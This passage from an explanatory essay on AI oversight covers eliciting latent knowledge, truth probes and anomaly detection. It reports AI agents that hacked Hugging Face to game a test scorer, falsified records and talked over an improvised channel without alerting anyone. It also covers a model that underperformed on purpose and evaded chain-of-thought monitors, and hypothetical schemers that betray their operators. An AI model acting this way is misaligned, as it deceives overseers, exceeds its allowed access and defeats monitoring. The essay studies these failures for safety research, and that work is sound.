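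The researchers used this method to look for signs that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. The descriptions suggested such suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. The rate was 4% in a sample of ordinary coding sessions, and both flagged sessions were about designing evaluations.

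Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It tended to fall when they made test prompts more realistic, and it rose when they altered the activations to make the model more aware of being tested. This is evidence that the measure moves in the right direction, but it doesn't show how often the descriptions are right.

The descriptions also contain many false details about the text the model was reading. For example, one might correctly identify the subject as Korean history but name a source the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust broad themes more than details, especially themes that recur across nearby words. They found that models trained to answer direct questions about activations could invent answers too, and that rewording a question changed scores by up to ten percentage points. *When Activation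 Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also raises the concern that training could leave an oracle unable to read the information it is supposed to reveal.

### When people can't check

The three main studies of 2026 all used questions whose answers people could check. Casademunt and colleagues could check answers against public facts, Villuri and colleagues knew which conclusions were valid, and Dingeto had answer keys. Success on such questions can't rule out the human simulator, which gives the same answers as an honest reporter whenever people are right.

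Let $s$ be a reporter's score on a set of questions that people always answer correctly. Testing changes the odds that it is honest by the ratio

$$\frac{P(s \mid \text{honest reporter})}{P(s \mid \text{human simulator})} = 1.$$

If the two were equally likely before the test, they are still equally likely after a million correct answers. The test can reveal that a method doesn't work, but not which of the two a method with a perfect score has found.

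A language model trained on human writing may already represent what people believe, so a probe may find those beliefs instead of the truth, even if the probe is too simple to contain its own model of human reasoning. Canavan and colleagues include human beliefs among the features that could be more prominent than truth. The "Unbiased AI" technique has the model write what a well-informed source would say, which is a kind of imitation. This works for Tiananmen Square, since well-informed people have written about it, but it wouldn't reveal a camera trick that no human understands.

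Researchers can get closer to the hard case by using questions that people answer badly even though the correct answers are known. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes one such task, where the model judges which of two blog posts is more likely to be by a man. Five human annotators were right only 60% of the time. A readout that imitated them would also score about 60%, so a much higher score would rule out imitation of these annotators, though not of a more perceptive reader.

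A related theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, 2026) shows that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the AI's behaviour can guarantee an honest AI, even when all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not rule out methods that examine a model's internals. But developers who choose a probe only by its answers to checkable questions face the same ambiguity about what the probe has learned. To resolve it, they would need evidence about how the probe produces those answers.

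### Unfamiliar cases

Readouts can also fail when a case differs from their training data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B. Each had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on, and several also worked well on other kinds. But probes trained on other kinds of statements failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on another kind of lie had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, so it tended to rank the false ones as more truthful.

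*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion after testing statements that were increasingly unlike a model's original training data. *DRIFT* (2026) is more encouraging. Its detector of factual errors usually had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.93 on question-and-answer datasets it hadn't been trained on. Dingeto's readout also lost at most five percentage points when moved between datasets, although they all consisted of exam-style questions.

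A readout can fail even when the model has the knowledge. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a probe that failed because researchers had fitted it in the wrong context, while another probe could separate true from false perfectly using the same activations. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a probe trained on every kind of statement worked across all the datasets. But an overseer can train a probe this way only on kinds of cases they already have and can label.

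Canavan and colleagues tested something close to a trusted set by training probes on computer commands that were all, or almost all, safe, then measuring how well the probes detected malicious ones. No method trained on these commands had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained on a separate set of easy labelled statements reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. The researchers warn that such failures could go unnoticed until they caused a catastrophe, because people most want these methods where they have no correct answers to test them against.

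Current methods can therefore recover much of what models know about checkable questions, particularly when the possible answers are listed. They recover much less when they have to name a secret without such a list, and nobody has shown that they work on questions whose answers people can't check.

Even a fairly accurate readout might not change what the vault's owner should do. Suppose it classifies 85% of safe plans and 85% of tampering plans correctly, an invented figure but similar to some of the better results. Of the 1,100 flagged plans in the earlier example, it would accept 850 safe ones and 15 that tamper, and reject 150 safe ones and 85 that tamper.

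| | Plans | Share that tamper |
|---|---|---|
| **All flagged plans** | 1,100 | 9% |
| **Accepted by the readout** | 865 | 1.7% |
| **Rejected by the readout** | 235 | 36% |

If carrying out a tampering plan causes a loss of 1,000, the owner should follow the readout only when setting a plan aside causes a loss between about 17 and 362. Below that range, the owner should set aside every flagged plan regardless of the readout, and above it, carry out every one. At a loss of 91, an owner who knows only that a plan was flagged would be indifferent between carrying it out and setting it aside. Following the readout would then reduce the average loss per flagged plan from 91 to 33, compared with 8 for a perfect reporter.

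The 85% figure is also hard to justify for these plans. They rely on unfamiliar mechanisms, so accuracy on familiar plans is weak evidence of accuracy on them. To measure accuracy on the flagged plans directly, the owner would have to know which of them tamper.

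## Strong, uncertain and adversarial models

The model also affects how much the owner loses by having flags instead of answers. A strong model often finds good plans that are unprecedented, an uncertain one may be unable to determine whether a plan involves tampering, and an adversarial one may be working against the owner.

### When the best plans are new

Let $n$ be the share of tasks for which the best safe plan uses a new mechanism, and let $j$ be the share of those plans that people can judge after a flag. The owner then has to give up the best safe plan on a fraction

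$$n(1-j)$$

of tasks. If a weak model needs new mechanisms for 5% of tasks and people can judge 80% of the flagged plans, the owner loses the best plan on 1% of tasks. If a much stronger model needs them for 60% of tasks and people can judge only one flagged plan in six, the figure is 50%. A perfect reporter would reduce it to zero in both cases. The numbers are invented, but greater capability probably makes both worse, because a plan that nobody would have thought of is often one that nobody can easily check.

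This hardly matters if a familiar plan does almost as well. Christiano wrote in the Alignment Research Center's post that how much a model can do using only familiar mechanisms depends on how its reasoning is organised. A model that plans everything with one general routine might rarely need a new mechanism, while a model with a separate routine for each kind of threat would often need one.

Xu gave Filan the example of a meteor that will kill everyone on Earth unless an AI does something extraordinary to deflect it. Another AI might use the meteor as a distraction to start a robot rebellion. Filan wasn't sure what notion of a mechanism would distinguish the two responses. If the detector flags both and the AI abstains, nothing deflects the meteor. With an honest reporter, overseers could ask whether people would be alive and in control afterward.

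Inspecting the flagged plan might not help. Xu also imagined an AI that has killed everyone except one person, who is trapped in a box with access to every sensor ever made. The AI has hacked all the sensors to show healthy people, so the person can't tell that everyone else is dead. Someone who judges a flagged plan by its predicted sensor readings is in much the same position, however many sensors there are.

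A strong policy can also keep the detector from raising a flag. In the vault, the detector examines the predictor, but a separate policy may choose the actions. If the policy understands the world better than the predictor, it might find a kind of tampering that the predictor doesn't represent. The predictor would then forecast a safe diamond for the normal reason, and the detector would pass the plan. Xu told Filan that the predictor has to be as good as whatever the policy uses to evaluate its actions. He didn't know how anyone could establish this, and suggested that the answer might involve ELK. A reporter attached to the weaker predictor would make the same mistake as the detector.

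Honest answers are also harder to get from a strong model, because a preference for simple reporters favours the human simulator once the predictor is large enough. We therefore have less reason to expect an honest reporter for very strong models, where a reporter would be most useful.

### A 70% chance that the diamond is safe

Suppose the predictor assigns a 70% probability to the diamond being safe and 30% to a thief having tampered with the camera. The images would be identical either way, so the predictor predicts with certainty that the footage will show a diamond. A calibrated reporter gives the owner a probability of 70%, and about 70% of the plans that receive that figure turn out to be safe.

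A detector can produce the same number if it attributes the forecast to separate reasons, as in Christiano's rule for the trusted set. Let $G$ be the complete set of good reasons. The rule takes the smallest share that any plausibly good set explains, and $G$ is one of those sets, so

$$\text{score}(x) \le \sum_{k \in G} a_k(x) \le P(\text{safe} \mid \text{looks safe}),$$

where $a_k(x)$ is the share of the forecast that comes from reason $k$. The score is therefore never higher than the probability from a calibrated reporter, provided that bad reasons are as rare in the trusted set as the owner assumes. The two numbers are equal only under some conditions. The next table uses the earlier trusted set in which locked doors were a familiar defence and tampering was rare enough to leave out.

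| Why the predictor expects to see a diamond | Detector's score | Reporter's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% locked doors, 30% tampering | 0.7 | 70% |
| 40% locked doors, 30% a new defence, 30% tampering | 0.4 | 70% |
| 70% a new defence, 30% tampering | 0 | 70% |
| The thief fakes the footage in every case, but has a 70% chance of failing to open the doors | 0 | 70% |

In the first row, the reasons are separate, the good one is familiar, and knowing the reason is enough to tell whether the diamond is safe. The second and third rows include benign novelty, which the detector can't distinguish from tampering. In the last row, the footage looks good because of tampering even when the diamond is safe. The detector correctly finds an abnormal mechanism, but the owner still can't tell from this whether the diamond is safe.

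The score also applies only to footage that looks safe. If there were a 20% chance that the camera would show an empty pedestal, and the remaining 80% of cases had the same 70/30 split, the score would still be 0.7. The owner could multiply 0.8 by 0.7 to get the overall chance of a safe diamond, which would be 56%.

Turning the score into a flag discards most of this information. A threshold of 0.9 makes sense if tampering causes a loss of 1,000 and setting a plan aside causes a loss of 100. But one night, setting a plan aside may cause a loss of 500. Suppose half the flagged plans score 0.7 and half score 0.1, and these scores are accurate probabilities that no tampering will occur. An owner who has only the flags faces an average tampering risk of 60%, and does best to set all the flagged plans aside, for a loss of 500 each. An owner who has the scores would carry out the plans that scored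 0.7, for an expected loss of 300 each, and set the others aside, which reduces the average loss to 400.

A reporter that answers only "safe" or "not safe" can lose the same information. The formal definition of ELK rules out an answer only if the model unambiguously knows a better one, so "safe" could be acceptable when the model's probability of safety is 70%.

Neither method can tell the owner which it is. Among 1,000 plans that put the predictor in exactly this state, about 300 tamper, and nothing in the predictor distinguishes them from the other 700. The remaining uncertainty, measured as entropy, is

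$$-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 0.3\log_2 0.3 \approx 0.88 \text{ bits},$$

compared with 1 bit for a coin toss. Reducing it takes new evidence, such as sending someone to look at the diamond. On the night when setting a plan aside causes a loss of 500, carrying out the 70% plan has an expected loss of 300. A reliable check would lower this to 150 plus the cost of the check, so it is worth making if it costs less than 150.

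The 70% may be wrong. Since both possibilities lead to the same images, training on those images doesn't penalise a predictor that gives 70% when the true frequency is 40%. Later footage might correct the estimate, for example by showing the thief with the diamond on another camera. Until then, both an honest reporter and the detector's attribution would repeat the error.

### A predictor that wants paperclips

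An adversarial model's forecast can differ from its beliefs. In the Alignment Research Center's post, Christiano describes a neural network that is trained to predict videos but chooses whatever outputs it expects to lead to the most paperclips. During training, it concludes that it must predict accurately to survive. After deployment, it gives deliberately false predictions that help a robot rebellion, which it expects to produce more paperclips.

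The same parts of the model are active in both periods, but Christiano hopes that a detector could still tell them apart by examining why the outputs vary. In training, they vary with the model's beliefs, while the decision to be honest stays the same. In deployment, they also vary with its strategy. As a worked example, suppose the model's forecast that the diamond will appear safe averages 0.70 in training and always matches its belief. On a new input, it believes the chance is 0.02 but outputs 0.99. The deviation from the average then has two parts:

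$$0.99 - 0.70 = \underbrace{(0.02 - 0.70)}_{\text{beliefs}} + \underbrace{(0.99 - 0.02)}_{\text{strategy}} = -0.68 + 0.97.$$

The strategic part was zero throughout training, so the detector should flag the case. An honest reporter could also expose the lie by reading the belief.

Christiano thought the same approach would work for an honest predictor that comes to believe it is in a simulation. The predictor might conclude that the simulation exists to influence predictors like itself, and that its creators will introduce errors at important moments. Its forecasts would then be accurate until one of those moments, when they would be wrong. The change in its reasoning would be the same kind of anomaly, even though the model wouldn't be trying to deceive anyone.

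### Day 50

Filan used the example of the model that checks for day 50 to question whether a planned betrayal always involves a new mechanism. The model's betrayal comes from the same plan and the same check as all its earlier good behaviour.

Xu replied that the check no longer gives the result it always gave in training. He would perhaps flag every case where something essentially constant in training has changed.

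He admitted that this would flag too much. A model that saw only dates before 2023 in training would trigger an alarm in 2024. Filan mentioned Bing's Sydney chatbot, whose users insisted that it was 2023, which no user had done during its training. False alarms also make the real one easier to miss. An inspector who has approved many harmless flags about unfamiliar dates might approve the one on day 50, since the flag doesn't show what the AI will do next.

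Matolcsi's objection is harder to answer because his schemer's plan doesn't set a date for betrayal. The schemer always takes whichever action is most useful for gaining power in the long term. That means behaving well during training and betraying its operators later, so in his view it betrays them for the same reason it behaved well.

Xu's reply can be extended to this case. He described a deceptive AI that constantly checks whether it could get away with murder and always finds during training that it couldn't. A full explanation of why such a model behaved well has to include both that it seeks power and that betrayal never looked worthwhile. The second part stops being true when the model chooses betrayal.

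Whether a detector could find that change depends on how the model makes the decision. The model might have a distinct internal signal for "betrayal would work" that stays off throughout training and then turns on. Or it might compare estimates that vary all the time. Suppose its estimated chance of success ranges from 0% to 45% in training, and it acts when the estimate passes 50%. At 51%, it is making the same comparison with a slightly larger number. Xu wouldn't want to flag a model for adding larger numbers than before with its usual algorithm, and it is hard to see what general rule would flag the betrayal but not the addition.

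Where the method works, its advantage over a reporter is that nobody needs to know what to ask. An owner who asks only whether the diamond is safe may get an honest "yes" even if the model is about to attack something else. Xu wants to check only whether the model is still doing what it did in training, without looking specifically for deception or hacked sensors. He thought this might be easier, but wasn't sure. A good reporter could reduce the advantage by answering broad questions such as "Is this model planning anything its operators would want to stop?", although these are less clear-cut than the questions ELK is meant to cover.

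An adversarial model may also evade detectors that read its activations.

### What alerts revealed about a real attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The alerts came from security tools that monitored computer systems. No detector compared the models' internal processing with a trusted set, so the two detailed reports published in August don't describe a test of mechanistic anomaly detection. The attack still shows how much overseers can learn from noticing unusual behaviour, and how much they have to find out afterward.

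According to OpenAI's technical report, its monitoring raised three relevant alerts.

| Date | What set off the alert | What responders found | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Unusual scanning inside the research network | Agents in a hacking test were exchanging messages through a system meant for something else | Let the test continue |
| July 5 | An outage in that system | Someone had gained unauthorised control of it | Took it offline, made changes and resumed tests on July 7 |
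| July 19 | Unusual account activity | It came from the same kind of test | Stopped the test and investigated further |

The alert on June 27 was correct, and responders traced it to the right internal test. They still had to judge whether the behaviour was dangerous, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. When OpenAI responded to the second alert, the leaders in charge didn't know about the agents' message board or understand why the agents' communication was important. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

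The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. The alert on July 19 concerned separate activity inside OpenAI, and at first nothing connected it to the attack. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after discovering an intruder on its own, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident.

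### Finding the motive

It took longer to work out why the agents did it. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for answers to help them pass the test. OpenAI's August report likewise describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reached a somewhat different conclusion. The investigators, two from METR, which studies the risks of advanced AI, and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to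 learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The evidence for this is only suggestive. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, an AI analyst classified about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. Nearly all showed some interest in the scorer, and most also showed interest in solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues thought the two motives were often ambiguous and didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

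The motive affects which remedies would work. Hiding the answers would do little to stop agents that are trying to fool the scorer, while removing impossible tasks would weaken both motives. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The investigators also had trouble getting reliable answers from their own tools. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the material. It produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the perspective of the agent it was studying. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies but couldn't rule them out. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, though the examples the investigators found were small and obvious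 tests.

Much of what the investigators wanted to know was written in plain English in the agents' reasoning, where they often acknowledged doing something their operators hadn't intended. But they didn't volunteer this to anyone. A search of the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none did so. Overseers could have learned this much by reading the text in time, without a new way to read the models' internal states.

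Soon after the attack became public, METR urged companies to study the motives behind such behaviour and how they arise in training, as The Decoder reported. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt didn't examine the training, but OpenAI did. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the attack, and that training had sometimes rewarded agents for it. In rare cases, agents had also learned to communicate through improvised channels. If developers had used cases from that training as a trusted set without removing these examples, a detector might have treated the same behaviour in July as normal.

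### When reasoning becomes less informative

After the attack, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of chains of thought. It uses AI systems to look for signs of problems such as deception, cheating and sabotage, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. Chains of thought can provide some of the explanation that a flag alone lacks, but this depends on the model writing down what overseers need to know.

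That may be becoming less reliable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra's system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines this as the reasoning containing less incriminating information about misbehaviour.

Astra is also better at controlling its own chain of thought. In adversarial tests, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection, so they don't show how often Astra would do this unprompted. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary-looking reasoning.

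When a model is harder to monitor, a fall in flags is harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose, for illustration, that Sol misbehaved 100 times and monitors caught 80 cases, while Astra received 40 flags. Astra misbehaved 50 times if the monitors were equally good at catching it, but 100 times, as often as Sol, if they caught only 40% of its misbehaviour. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned, and its other tests support this, so Astra probably did misbehave less. But the company also concluded that developers need ways to examine models beyond reading their chains of thought.

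Future models may produce even less text to read. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing any text. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra's reasoning than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.
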